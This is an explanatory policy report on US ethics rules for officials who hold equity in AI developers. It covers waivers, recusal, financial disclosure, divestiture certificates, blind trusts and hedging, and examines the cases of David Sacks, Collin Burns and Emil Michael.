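The regulations direct the decision-maker to consider, among other factors, how large the holding is relative to the official's total assets. A $2 million stake is two-thirds of the wealth of someone with $3 million, but at most 0.2% of a billionaire's. This makes some sense because the billionaire has less reason to care about the stake. But it also lets the richest officials keep the largest holdings, which is likely to look bad to everyone else.

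Waivers under subsection (b)(3) are only for federal advisory committee members who are special government employees, meaning they serve no more than 130 days in a year. The appointing official reads the expert's financial report and certifies that the need for the expert's services outweighs the potential for a conflict. Unlike the (b)(1) test, this test doesn't require the interest to be small, so an expert with $20 million of Anthropic stock could in principle get a waiver if the committee's need for them were great enough.

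Under authority delegated by the President, agency heads can grant waivers to their own staff, and the White House Counsel can grant them to White House staff and members of presidential committees. David Sacks, who became the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025, worked under (b)(1) waivers.

Anyone can ask an agency for a copy of a waiver, although the agency may remove information exempt from release under freedom of information law. The requester first has to know that the waiver exists. OGE said in 2024 that it planned to list the people who receive (b)(1) waivers in its online collection of disclosures, which should make those waivers easier to find. The announcement did not cover (b)(3) waivers, which may well involve larger conflicts.

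Special government employees on advisory committees need no waiver to work on general matters that affect their regular employer, provided that the matter affects the employer only as one member of a class. The regulations' example is a chemist who helps write standards for AIDS vaccine trials while working for a company developing such a vaccine. The exemption covers the conflict arising from the chemist's job, but not one arising from any stock in the employer.

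This exemption would let a salaried Google researcher advise on safety standards for the AI industry, as long as the researcher's Alphabet stock was within the limits. But a standard that affected only a handful of companies might not be general enough to qualify. A similar exemption covers officials on leave from universities, and under the regulations it does not apply to a programme whose grants only two or three universities could realistically win.

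### Recent employers and the appearance of bias

An expert who sells every share before taking office no longer has a financial interest under section 208, but may still have to stay out of matters involving their former employer. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standards of Ethical Conduct for Employees of the Executive Branch* (2014) contains a separate rule on the appearance of bias. For one year after leaving a company, officials should not work on a matter to which it is a party if a reasonable person who knew the facts would question their impartiality. Their agency can authorize them to do so if the government's need for them outweighs the concern.

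Unlike section 208, the appearance rule covers only matters with specific parties, so a recent Anthropic employee with no stock left could help write a standard for the whole industry in their first week. The rule is broader than section 208 in that it covers the financial interests of everyone in the official's household, including an unmarried partner. Breaking it can lead to discipline but is not in itself a crime.

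The one-year period becomes two if the former employer made an "extraordinary payment" of more than $10,000. This is a payment outside the employer's usual pay and benefits programmes, decided on after the employer learned that the person might enter government. If Anthropic let a departing researcher's RSUs vest early as a special favour, the researcher could be barred from Anthropic's cases for two years. Recruits would avoid this by waiting for their next ordinary vesting date before they resign.

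### Public and confidential reports

Senior officials file a public report, Form 278e. Less senior staff file a confidential one, Form 450, if their agency decides their duties require it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General Provisions* on disclosure gives the two systems somewhat different purposes. Public reports are meant to give citizens confidence in the government, while confidential ones help an agency find conflicts of interest among its staff.

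| | Form 278e | Form 450 |
|---|---|---|
| Who files | Senior officials, including most agency heads | Less senior staff in designated posts, and most special government employees |
| Who can read it | Anyone who requests it | The agency's ethics staff and OGE |
| Assets to report | Those worth more than $1,000, or that produced more than $200 of income | Those worth more than $1,000, plus some that produced income |
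| Values | In bands, from $1,001–$15,000 to over $50 million | None |
| Deadlines | Within 30 days of starting, then by 15 May each year | Within 30 days of starting, then by 15 February each year |
| Share trades | A separate report within 45 days of a trade over $1,000 | No separate report |

The lowest band on Form 278e ends at $15,000, the same as the limit for matters with specific parties. A journalist can therefore see from the form whether an official's holding in Anthropic was above the limit when the official filed. Form 450 doesn't list values, so an ethics officer who sees "Anthropic stock" on it has to ask how much it is worth. But the form does cover outside positions, debts, gifts, and agreements and arrangements with other employers, so a promise of a job to return to should appear on it.

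The bands are much less informative for large fortunes. A $60 million stake and an Anthropic co-founder's $20 billion would both appear as "over $50 million".

Shares in private companies create another difficulty because they have no market price. The Code of Federal Regulations lets public filers use any of several measures to value them, including a recent appraisal, the company's book value or the original purchase price with the date of purchase. An official who paid $40,000 for OpenAI stock now worth $2 million could report the purchase price, which falls in the $15,001–$50,000 band. An AI agency could avoid this by requiring officials to report the number of shares they hold and the price at the company's latest funding round or staff share sale.

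The Trump administration created a category called Schedule Policy/Career for career staff who influence policy, and made them easier to dismiss. Moving a post into this category could have required its holder to file a public financial report. In July 2026, the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) issued *Exempting Certain Career Federal Employees From Ethics Reporting Requirements*, which keeps each post's filing status the same as before the move. OGE argued that public filing would unnecessarily burden these employees and ethics staff. If a career AI evaluator were moved into the category, their finances would therefore stay as private as before, even though the government had decided that the job influences policy.

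### What recusal would take from the head of a testing office

Suppose the head of a US office that tests AI models from five developers owns $2 million of listed Anthropic shares, has no waiver and promises to stay out of Anthropic's affairs. The head would have to stand aside from more of the office's work than that promise covers.

| Duty | Could the head do it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the test report on an Anthropic model | No | Anthropic is a party |
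| Supervise the team that tests the model | No | Direct and active supervision counts as taking part |
| Negotiate access to Anthropic's unreleased models | No | An agreement with Anthropic is a particular matter |
| Set a testing standard for all frontier developers | No | The developers are a distinct class, and the shares exceed the $25,000 limit |
| Approve the test report on a rival's model | Sometimes | It depends on whether the result would predictably affect Anthropic |
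| Hire an engineer from Anthropic | Yes | A special exemption covers hiring from a company whose listed shares the official owns |
| Advise on the use of AI across the economy | Yes | This is broad policy |
| Manage the office's payroll and premises | Yes | Anthropic's share price does not depend on them |

If the office tests four models a year from each developer, the head would have to stand aside from at least four of the twenty reports. If rivals' results predictably moved Anthropic's share price, the head would have to stand aside from all twenty. Losing the head's work on the standard would probably hurt the office most, because the standard shapes every later test and is where the office most needs an expert in charge.

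If the head of an AI agency recuses, a deputy could take over, but the head could not supervise the deputy on these matters. The deputy would have to report to the head's superior, who may know little about AI. Staff would also need to know which files to keep from the head. Under the regulations, an official usually doesn't have to put a recusal in writing unless an ethics agreement or the agency requires it. For the head of an AI agency, a written and published recusal would be better, because developers and governments could then check it against the decisions the head signed.

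The table would look the same if the head owned $30,000 of Anthropic stock instead of $2 million, since both amounts are above every limit. A head with $30,000 could easily sell, which would immediately restore all these duties except any that the appearance rule still covered because of the head's recent work at Anthropic.

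## When must shares be sold, and does a blind trust help?

A head of testing who kept $2 million of Anthropic stock would have to give up the most important parts of the job. The head could choose to sell, but a US agency can also require it. No government-wide law bans federal employees from owning any particular investment. *Prohibited financial interests*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), lets an agency ban a class of investments for some or all of its staff if owning them would make a reasonable person doubt the agency's impartiality. The agency can also order one employee to sell if recusal would remove work central to the job or if no colleague could readily take over that work.

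In the regulation's example, an Air Force employee who owns $33,778 of stock in an aircraft engine maker is being considered for promotion to a post developing a new fighter. The Air Force can require the employee to sell the stock as a condition of the promotion. An AI testing office could probably justify an order to sell on both grounds, especially if it were so small that nobody else there could lead its work on safety standards.

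The power to order a sale also covers stock options and contingent rights to equity, presumably including unvested RSUs, and it extends to some unpaid positions. For example, the Bureau of Land Management may require an official to resign as unpaid vice president of a wild horse charity that comments on the bureau's grassland rules. An AI agency with the same power could require an evaluator to leave the board of a nonprofit that owned part of a frontier developer.

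The employee gets a reasonable time to sell, which depends partly on how marketable the investment is. The limit is 90 days unless the agency finds unusual hardship. Until the sale is complete, the employee must stay out of matters that affect the holding.

### The nuclear and drug regulators

Two US regulators ban their staff from investing in the industries they oversee. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. Both bans also apply to spouses and minor children. The table draws on the NRC's *Supplemental Standards of Ethical Conduct for Employees of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1994), the FDA's *Fact Sheet*, and *5 CFR Part 5501*, the rules of the FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS).

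| | NRC | FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Staff covered | Commissioners, senior executives and other staff with regulatory duties | All employees |
| Part-time advisers | Covered if they sit on the reactor safety committee or the licensing panel | Exempt |
| Companies | Those on a list that the NRC publishes at least once a year | Those with at least 10% of sales from FDA-regulated products, and those without sales that are working on such products |
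| Small holdings | Banned | Up to $15,000 in a company, for staff who file no financial disclosure report |
| Funds | Banned if they specialize in energy or utilities and have over 25% in listed companies | Banned if they aim to concentrate on regulated companies |

The NRC chooses which posts to cover mostly by what their holders do. The list in NRC (2026) includes resident inspectors and the licensing panel's law clerks, but not ordinary computing or personnel staff. Most of the finance office is also exempt, apart from the team that works on licence fees. An AI agency could use the same approach to cover its evaluators and inspectors without making its accountants sell their shares.

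Covered staff may not own securities "in any amount" in a company on the prohibited list, according to NRC (2025). The list includes the parents of nuclear companies and some engineering firms that serve reactors. A similar list for AI would therefore include Alphabet and SpaceX, and might include a chip supplier such as Nvidia. The FDA's sales test would suit AI less well, because Alphabet could fall outside it if AI models brought in less than 10% of its revenue. But the FDA also covers companies that have not yet sold anything, and an AI agency would need to do the same for labs that have not released a model.

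The FDA's $15,000 limit applies to the whole family's stake, which must also be under 1% of the company's equity. All such holdings together must make up less than half of the family's investments. The FDA values the stake when the employee acquires it or, if they already held it, when they join the agency. A later rise in the share price therefore doesn't force a sale, although it may require recusal.

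FDA staff may also keep a pension or other employee benefit from a regulated company if it doesn't force them to recuse themselves from central duties. An AI agency shouldn't copy that wording, because former lab staff could argue that stock options are an employee benefit. The agency could exempt pensions by name and exclude equity from the exemption.

Another weakness is that FDA employees can comply by giving their shares to anyone except a spouse or minor child. An official could give an adult daughter $1 million of stock, and section 208 would not treat her interest as the official's either.

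### How a certificate of divestiture postpones the tax

An order to sell can produce a large tax bill. Since 1989, section 1043 of the US tax code has let officials postpone the tax on their capital gains if they first get a certificate of divestiture from OGE. The eCFR sets out the procedure:

1. The employee writes to their agency's ethics official, describes the shares and how they acquired them, and agrees to sell.
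2. The ethics official sends the request to OGE, with the employee's latest financial report and an explanation of why the sale is necessary.
3. OGE's director issues the certificate.
4. The employee sells the shares and, within 60 days of the sale, puts the proceeds into US government debt or diversified funds.
5. The employee reports the sale and the reinvestment to the Internal Revenue Service and elects to defer the gain.

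An employee can't get a certificate of divestiture for shares they have already sold. In one of the regulation's examples, a nominee to a defence post sells her stock straight after her confirmation hearing and asks for a certificate once she is in office, and OGE has to refuse. An AI expert who sold everything before their first day, as an agency would probably prefer, would also lose the tax deferral.

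Applying for a certificate does not extend the deadline for the sale. The employee must also agree to sell everything that creates the conflict, except any amount the regulations exempt. Someone with $25,000 of stock in a company bidding for their agency's contract could keep $15,000 and get a certificate for the rest.

### A $20 million gain

Suppose an official paid $1 million for shares that are now worth $21 million. The top federal rate on long-term capital gains is 20%, and a separate tax on investment income adds 3.8%. Both rates date from 2013. Without a certificate, the federal tax is:

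$20,000,000 × (0.20 + 0.038) = $4,760,000

With a certificate, the official can put the whole $21 million into an index fund and pay no federal tax on the gain that year. The tax authorities then treat the fund as if it had cost $1 million, so the $20 million gain becomes taxable when the official sells the fund. If the official reinvests only $15 million, about $1.4 million in tax on the other $6 million is due immediately. State taxes may add to these figures.

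The certificate is worth much less than $4.76 million, because it only postpones the tax. If the fund grows by 5% a year and the official sells it after four years, the deferral leaves them about $780,000 better off after federal tax. The certificate can be worth far more to an official who keeps the fund until death, because under current law heirs generally inherit a fund at its market value for tax purposes, so nobody pays tax on the original gain.

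### Who cannot use a certificate, and what it leaves out

The U.S. Code's *Sale of property to comply with conflict-of-interest requirements* limits tax deferral to federal judges and executive branch employees, their spouses and dependent children, and certain trustees. It excludes special government employees, so a part-time adviser whom an agency orders to sell shares has to pay the tax at once. State employees do not qualify either, as OGE's *Individuals Eligible for Certificates of Divestiture* (1995) confirms.

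Staff of an international organization don't qualify for the certificate because they are not federal employees. A US official on loan to an international AI agency might still count as one. But the certificate must be based on a federal conflict-of-interest rule or a congressional committee's request, so the international agency's own ethics code would not be enough.

An American expert who sold the shares in the example to join an international agency would therefore owe $4.76 million in tax straight away, equal to 27 years of an Under-Secretary-General's net base salary. Much of this tax would fall due eventually anyway, but that might not reassure a recruit. The agency couldn't solve this itself, because governments decide how to tax their own citizens.

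Certificates also don't cover ordinary income, which includes much of what AI researchers earn from equity. The US taxes RSUs as pay when the company delivers the shares. At the top federal rate of 37%, the income tax on $20 million of RSUs would be about $7.4 million. The researcher owes this tax whether or not an agency orders a sale, so it isn't a cost of the ethics rules. A certificate can still defer the tax on any rise in the share price after delivery.

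Stock options are harder to deal with. In another of the regulation's examples, an employee of the Department of Commerce must sell stock that came from exercising options. The gain counts as ordinary income, so OGE can't issue a certificate of divestiture. Option holders can often choose when to exercise, so an order to divest may make them pay tax years earlier.

### Why a blind trust doesn't hide Anthropic stock

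Under US ethics law, a blind trust protects an official only if the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) certifies it. The official proposes a trustee, which must be a bank or investment adviser that is independent of the official's family and in which no individual owns more than 10%. Officials may tell prospective trustees that they want growth or income, but may not ask for stocks in a particular industry. OGE then checks the trust document against its model and certifies it before anyone signs.

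After that, the official and the trustee can communicate about the trust only in writing, on a short list of subjects, and OGE reads the messages first. The official learns the trust's total value each quarter and its income each year, but not what it owns. The trustee files the trust's tax return and may not show it to the official.

Despite these precautions, the official knows what they put into the trust, so Section 208 continues to apply to the original shares until the trustee reports that it has sold all of them or that less than $1,000 worth remains.

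Suppose an official transfers $20 million of Anthropic stock to a blind trust and the trustee sells 99% of it in the first month. The trust still holds $200,000 of the stock, so the trustee does not tell the official about the sales and the official must continue to recuse. The official may well assume that the trust still holds most of the original stock, and so has as much reason as before to want the share price to rise.

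The quarterly reports may also reveal too much. If Anthropic's shares fell by 20% over a quarter and the trust's value went from $20 million to $16 million, the official could infer that the trustee had sold almost nothing.

A blind trust works better once the trustee has sold the original shares. Conflict-of-interest law doesn't apply to the trustee's later purchases, because the official doesn't know about them. The trustee can defer the tax on the sale by using a certificate of divestiture, but must then put the proceeds into government debt or diversified funds. The official could get almost the same result without paying a trustee by selling the shares personally and buying an index fund.

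Officials can't use a blind trust to avoid a ban on certain shares, because they may not put a banned asset into one. Shares under a lock-up can go into a trust only with OGE's approval, since trust assets must normally be free of restrictions on sale. Even then, the trustee couldn't sell the shares until the lock-up ended.

### Qualified diversified trusts

A qualified diversified trust avoids the problem of the known holding by limiting what the official can put in. It accepts only securities that are easy to sell, with no more than 5% of the total in one company and 20% in one sector. Conflict-of-interest law doesn't apply to these assets even at the start. To include $20 million of Anthropic stock, an official would need a portfolio of at least:

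$20,000,000 ÷ 0.05 = $400,000,000

Even that wouldn't help an AI regulator, because the initial portfolio can't include companies with substantial activities in the official's main area of responsibility. The official would have to sell the Anthropic shares first.

### An Anthropic researcher who joins an agency in January 2027

Suppose a researcher leaves Anthropic and starts work on Monday 4 January 2027 at a US agency with a ban like the NRC's. The researcher has 100,000 shares, vested options to buy 50,000 more at $2.91 each, and 40,000 unvested RSUs. Assume the lock-up also covers any shares bought with the options.

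The NRC's 90 days start at appointment, so the deadline would be 4 April. The FDA's 90 days start when the employee's first financial report is due, which is 30 days after they join. On that schedule, the researcher would have until 4 May.

| Holding | Value at $83 a share | Can the researcher sell by 4 April? | Can the researcher give it away? | What happens otherwise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 shares already free of the lock-up | $830,000 | Yes | Yes | Recusal until they go |
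| 35,000 shares that become free after the 2026 results | $2.9 million | Only if Anthropic reports in time | Not before they become free | Recusal |
| 55,000 shares locked until later in 2027 | $4.6 million | No | Not while locked | Recusal, with an extension or waiver |
| Vested options on 50,000 shares | $4.0 million after the exercise cost | No | Generally not | Recusal, unless the researcher gives them up |
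| 40,000 unvested RSUs | $3.3 million | No | No | The researcher normally forfeits them on leaving |

A lock-up can prevent gifts as well as sales. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many Anthropic employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until spring.

If Anthropic publishes its results in time, the researcher can sell 45,000 shares by 4 April for about $3.7 million. The other 55,000 are still worth about 300 times the $15,000 limit for matters with specific parties, so the researcher would need a waiver or would have to recuse themselves until they could sell those shares.

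The agency could extend the deadline because of hardship. The NRC's chair can also let an employee keep a banned security when "legal constraints" prevent its sale, and might accept a lock-up as such a constraint. Neither step would end the recusal. A start date in late 2027 would avoid most of the problem, but the agency would lose the researcher's help for most of a year.

The options could be the most expensive part of the move. Companies often give leavers only about three months to exercise their vested options. Exercising all 50,000 would cost the researcher $145,500. If they are ordinary, non-qualified options and the shares are worth $83 each, the $4 million gain would also count as pay and incur roughly $1.5 million in federal income tax, but the researcher can't yet sell the new shares to raise the money. Letting the options lapse would remove the conflict, but the researcher would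 give up the $4 million gain.

The free shares are simpler to sell, but the researcher should get a certificate first. If they were worth $3 each when the researcher acquired them, selling 10,000 at $83 each would produce a gain of $800,000, and a certificate could defer about $190,000 of federal tax. The researcher must also not trade on important information that Anthropic hasn't published, such as the result of a recent training run, even to meet an agency's deadline, which is no defence to a charge of insider trading.

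If the researcher forfeited the unvested RSUs on leaving Anthropic, that part of the conflict would end that day. If Anthropic instead granted a leave of absence and let the RSUs continue to vest, the ban would probably cover them, because it includes contingent ownership. An agency that agreed to the leave would have an employee with a conflict of interest throughout it.

### Gifts to charity

Giving shares to an independent charity removes the donor's financial interest in them. US donors generally owe no capital gains tax on donated shares and can often deduct the gift, so this may appeal to a researcher who already planned to give money away.

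A donor-advised fund is a weaker solution. The donor no longer owns the shares, so section 208 presumably doesn't apply to them. But as long as the fund keeps its Anthropic stock, a donor who wants the fund to pay for malaria nets still has a reason to hope the company does well. An agency could accept such gifts as divestment only if the fund sold the shares at once. A gift to a family foundation doesn't even remove the legal conflict if the official is a director or trustee of the foundation.

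Anthropic also matches some employee donations. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) puts the top rate at three to one. At that rate, a researcher who gives $1 million could bring in another $3 million for the charity. If Anthropic still owed that money when the researcher joined the agency, the researcher would have a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Disclosure forms should ask about promised matches as well as completed gifts.

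An agency could hardly count the co-founders' pledge as divestment, especially since Canelakes calls it "voluntary, revocable".

### Hedging

An official who can't sell could try to cancel out the risk. A put option, for instance, gives its owner the right to sell a share at a set price. Suppose the researcher buys puts at $75 on the 55,000 locked-up shares, which are trading at $83. Ignoring the cost of the puts, the most the researcher can lose is:

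55,000 × ($83 − $75) = $440,000

The puts limit how much the researcher could lose if a strict decision lowers the share price, but the researcher still keeps the full gain if a lenient decision raises it.

A short sale, which pays off when the price falls, can cancel both gains and losses if it matches the shareholding exactly. But US tax law generally treats such a complete hedge as a sale, so the official owes tax while still unable to sell the shares. If the short position is larger than the shareholding, the official profits when Anthropic does badly.

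Lock-up agreements commonly prohibit hedging as well. An NRC-style ban would rule it out even without a lock-up, because the NRC includes puts, calls and short positions among the securities that covered staff may not own. To allow hedging, an agency would need to write an exception and then check that the hedge still matched the shares.

### Private shares that need the company's consent

Officials may be unable to sell shares like OpenAI's without the company's consent. OGE's regulations make some allowance for this, because a reasonable time to sell depends on how marketable the investment is. But taking more than 90 days to sell still requires a finding of unusual hardship, and nobody outside OpenAI can know when the company will next let staff sell their shares.

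Giving the shares away may need the same consent as selling them. A diversified trust can't take them because they have no daily market price. A blind trust would need OGE's approval and would then face the same restrictions on selling. An official could sign a private contract promising a buyer the future proceeds, but would still legally own the shares, and the contract might breach OpenAI's transfer rules.

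The official could also offer to give the shares back to OpenAI for nothing. That would end the conflict, but few people would give up $2 million of stock. Most would have to recuse themselves until the next company-run sale, so the agency would need to decide before hiring them whether it could wait that long.

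## How have governments applied these rules to AI officials?

In the best-documented US cases since 2025, the government has let AI officials keep many of their investments and used waivers or recusal to handle the conflicts. Britain appears to have been stricter with the first chair of its AI taskforce.

### David Sacks

In December 2024, Donald Trump chose David Sacks, the billionaire co-founder of the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, as White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. The job was part-time, which made Sacks a special government employee. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren cited reports that Trump's team had scaled the role back because Sacks did not want to give up Craft or take a full-time post that needed Senate confirmation.

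Sacks and Craft sold more than $200 million of crypto assets, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks personally. He kept hard-to-sell stakes in private crypto companies, along with some funds that held crypto assets or might buy them later. The White House gave him a waiver on 5 March 2025, reasoning that the private stakes were under 3.8% of his investment assets and "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect his work, which is the legal test for this kind of waiver.

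A small percentage of a large fortune can still be a lot of money. The total value of Sacks's investments is not public, but if it were $1 billion, the private crypto stakes could be worth up to:

$1,000,000,000 × 0.038 = $38,000,000

On that assumption, Sacks could have lost the whole amount and still kept 96% of his investments, so the White House had a reasonable argument. But he would have had almost twice as much at stake as the expert with $20 million in the earlier example. Partners in venture capital firms also usually take a share of the profits on other people's money, which a percentage of personal assets may not include.

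The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* quotes the waiver as covering "particular matters of general applicability" in the crypto industry. That wording would allow Sacks to help write a rule for every crypto company, but it would not cover a case against just one of them.

A second waiver, for AI, followed in June. Axios (2025), citing a White House memo, reported that Sacks was selling his holdings in xAI, Meta and similar companies. The NPR story *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (Michigan Public, 2025) adds Amazon to the list of sales, but also reports that Sacks and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI.

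Most of those 400 are presumably not frontier developers. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that opposes corporate influence in government, lists the defence contractor Anduril and the AI coding start-up Replit among Craft's investments. Companies like these can gain from light regulation of AI because they build products with it. An agency that required its staff to sell only their shares in AI labs would have cleared Sacks once he no longer held shares in xAI, Meta and Amazon.

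In December 2025, Sacks helped shape an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that the waivers were a "sham" that lacked rigorous analysis, and compared them to a presidential pardon granted in advance. The comparison is fair in that a valid waiver permits work that would otherwise be a crime. But Congress wrote waivers into the law, so the dispute is over whether the White House applied the test properly. Outsiders can't settle that without knowing what the 400 investments are worth.

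Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments, and that "it's actually cost me a lot of money to serve". This may well be true, since someone who sold xAI shares in 2025 missed the later rise in their value. But any gain he gave up on xAI doesn't reduce the incentive from the investments he kept.

He also said that the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) had approved the waivers. But according to Warren's letter, the March waiver states that the White House had to consult OGE but could make the decision itself. Trump had fired OGE's Senate-confirmed director about a month before that waiver.

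Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist who wants AI labs to pause work on superintelligence, told NPR that he was less bothered by Sacks's conflicts of interest than by his judgement. Selling all 400 investments would not have addressed that objection.

The Revolving Door Project also objects to Sacks's work on chip exports. It reports that he negotiated a deal in May 2025 for the United Arab Emirates to buy 500,000 American AI chips, and that he held investments in the company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. The deal came before the June waiver. But the group does not give the size of the holding or the date of any sale, and a small enough holding would not have needed a waiver.

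### The 130-day limit

Sacks could keep working for Craft and being paid by it only while he was a special government employee, a status limited to 130 days of service in any 365. In September 2025, eight members of Congress wrote to ask him for a list of the days he had worked. They calculated that he would have reached the limit on 25 July if he had worked every business day since the inauguration (Senator Warren's office, 2025).

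Craft said that Sacks was splitting each week between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit, and the White House said it counted only the days on which he did government work. Sacks himself had planned to spend half his time in Washington. A year has about 250 working days after public holidays, so half of them is:

250 × 0.5 = 125

That leaves five days to spare. OGE counts any day on which a special government employee does more than trivial work, so a few phone calls from California on days not already counted could have put Sacks over the limit. The White House has not published a count, so nobody outside it can check whether he stayed within the limit. An international agency that gave part-time advisers lighter rules would need to log their days and publish the totals.

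Sacks left the post in March 2026 and became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The Revolving Door Project counts 12 of the council's 13 members as industry executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments. As advisory committee members, they could presumably get the other kind of waiver, which does not require the financial interest to be small.

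### Collin Burns

The Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, often before their release. He lost the post in April 2026. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department chose someone else while Burns was still completing the hiring process, but Goldman (2026) wrote in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that he was dismissed after a few days in the job.

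The department said only that it had decided to go in a different direction. Unnamed officials told reporters that they had not known about the appointment. Burns's ties to Anthropic are a plausible reason why Burns had to leave, because the company was in a bitter dispute with the administration. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary had declared it a supply chain risk. But no official has publicly confirmed this.

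It is also unclear whether Burns had given up Anthropic equity for the job, as has been claimed. Neither Mitchell nor Goldman mentions any equity, and the Office of Government Ethics has no certificate of divestiture for him on its public list. The missing certificate proves little, because Burns would have forfeited unvested equity by leaving Anthropic and could not have got a certificate for any shares he had sold before taking office.

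If Burns had sold everything, the rule on the appearance of bias could still have kept him out of Anthropic's own cases for a year after he left the company, but he could have done the rest of the job. If the administration objected to his past at Anthropic, it was worried about loyalty, and selling shares can't prove that someone has no loyalty to former colleagues.

Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, had joined the same body earlier, in 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. The Office of Government Ethics lists a 2024 certificate of divestiture for him but does not name the assets, so they may have had nothing to do with OpenAI. The Biden administration evidently accepted a former lab researcher, while the Trump administration dropped one within days. Between the two appointments, the government's relations with the labs had changed, though ethics law barely had.

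People also move from the government to the labs. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, later joined Anthropic, and Goldman suggests that Anthropic's hiring of former Biden officials may have soured its relations with Trump's team. An international agency would have to satisfy many governments, any of which might be in a dispute with a candidate's former employer. It could reduce this risk by agreeing on its recusal rules before naming anyone. A government that objected to a candidate would then have to explain why those rules were not enough.

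The new director, Chris Fall, came from the research nonprofit MITRE and had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. The Office of Government Ethics lists a certificate of divestiture for a Christopher Fall at the Commerce Department, which suggests that even candidates from outside the AI labs may have assets to sell.

### Emil Michael

Emil Michael, a former Uber executive, became the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering in May 2025. He owned shares in xAI through an entity called KQ Partners. IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?* reports, citing ethics filings, that he sold them on 9 January 2026 for between $5 million and $25 million. The article's headline puts the sale at $24 million, but the filing gives only the range.

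The Pentagon was an xAI customer while Michael owned the shares. MeriTalk's *Sen. Warren Questions Pentagon’s Use of Musk’s Grok AI* reports that it had awarded the company a $200 million contract for its Grok chatbot by September 2025. In a March 2026 letter, two months after the sale, Senator Warren's office (2026) objected to a reported decision to let xAI into classified systems. If officials were working on that decision before 9 January, Michael would have had to stay out of it unless he had a waiver.

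These dates do not show that he broke the law, because section 208 did not forbid him to own the shares while other officials bought Grok. A published recusal, with its start date and the name of the official who took over, would let outsiders check whether he complied.

Michael's dispute with Anthropic shows how shares in one AI developer can create a conflict of interest in decisions about its rivals. Lazarus (2026) reported in *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official leading the war* that he was leading the Pentagon's side by 27 February 2026, seven weeks after he sold his xAI shares on 9 January. Anthropic competes with xAI, so a ban on Anthropic could have raised the value of those shares. Selling them removed that incentive from then on, but not for any part he may have played in the dispute before the sale.

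The sale came almost eight months after Michael took office. Officials usually have 90 days to complete a sale that their agency orders, although private shares like xAI's can take longer to sell. The Office of Government Ethics lists five certificates of divestiture for Michael, four with consecutive numbers and one issued later in 2025. An official must get the certificate before selling, so the later one could be for the xAI shares, but the list doesn't name the assets.

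IBTimes UK notes that there is no clear record of who bought the shares or how Michael acquired them. Listed shares usually sell to anonymous investors at the market price, but the buyer of private shares could be the company itself, or someone who overpays because they want a favour from the official. An AI agency should therefore ask for the buyer's name and the price per share whenever staff sell private stock.

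Michael reportedly also sold shares in Perplexity, an AI search company that uses other developers' models alongside its own. A list of frontier developers might well omit Perplexity, even though a decision about its suppliers could affect its business.

Michael's influence over developers has grown since then. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* describes him as a member of Trump's "super intelligence" task force and reports that he threatened uncooperative companies with export controls. An official who still owned xAI shares would probably have to recuse themselves from much of that work.

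### The US Tech Force

The Tech Force brings technologists into government for up to two years, and some remain employees of the companies they came from. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, launched it in December 2025 with a target of about 1,000 people. Dille's list of the first partner companies includes OpenAI, xAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft but not Anthropic.

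Staff on leave from these companies have no general duty to sell their stock, and their unvested RSUs can keep vesting. Section 209 makes it a crime to pay or receive outside pay for government work. OPM asked the Justice Department whether the vesting counted as such pay, and the department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt of Standardized Restricted* (March 2026) concluded that it generally does not.

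The opinion concerns an imaginary employee of "Company A", a large listed technology company. The company awarded the employee RSUs in December 2024, to vest in equal quarterly instalments over three years. In January 2026 the employee began a year in government on unpaid leave. Four of the twelve instalments would vest during that year. If the whole award were worth $600,000, the employee would receive:

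$600,000 × 4 ÷ 12 = $200,000

The company would be giving a federal employee something valuable, but section 209 bans only compensation for government service. The Justice Department interprets this as requiring "an intentional, direct link" between the compensation and the service, and it uses six factors to decide whether that link exists.

| Factor | Why the Justice Department was satisfied | What could change the answer |
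|---|---|---|
| The company's dealings with the agency | Company A is a contractor but has many other customers | A small agency, or a contract that provides much of the company's revenue |
| The employee's power to help the company | The employee makes no policy and recuses from matters that affect the company | A policymaking job or a failure to recuse |
| The company's stated intent | Partner companies will confirm that they are not paying for government work | Little, because this factor carries little weight |
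| Other motives for the payment | RSUs reward past work and encourage staff to stay with the company | A discretionary award close to the employee's nomination |
| Whether people outside government get the same | Staff on medical, parental or personal leave also keep vesting | Better benefits for government leave than for leave to do another job |
| The basis of the payment | The company fixed the amounts and dates in 2024 | Terms that depend on the government job |

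The reasoning is sensible, though limited. Company A would deliver the same shares on the same days if the employee spent the year caring for a baby instead, so it is hard to call them payment for government work. The Justice Department also treated options that vest only with time in much the same way as RSUs.

Even if a company isn't paying an employee for their government work, the employee can still have a reason to favour the company while doing it. Section 208 addresses this conflict, but OPM asked the Justice Department to assume that staff would recuse from any matter affecting their employer, so the department's opinion doesn't show that recusal would work. The opinion also warns that granting new RSUs during government service could break the law, and it advises companies to make any discretionary awards before they start deciding whom to nominate.

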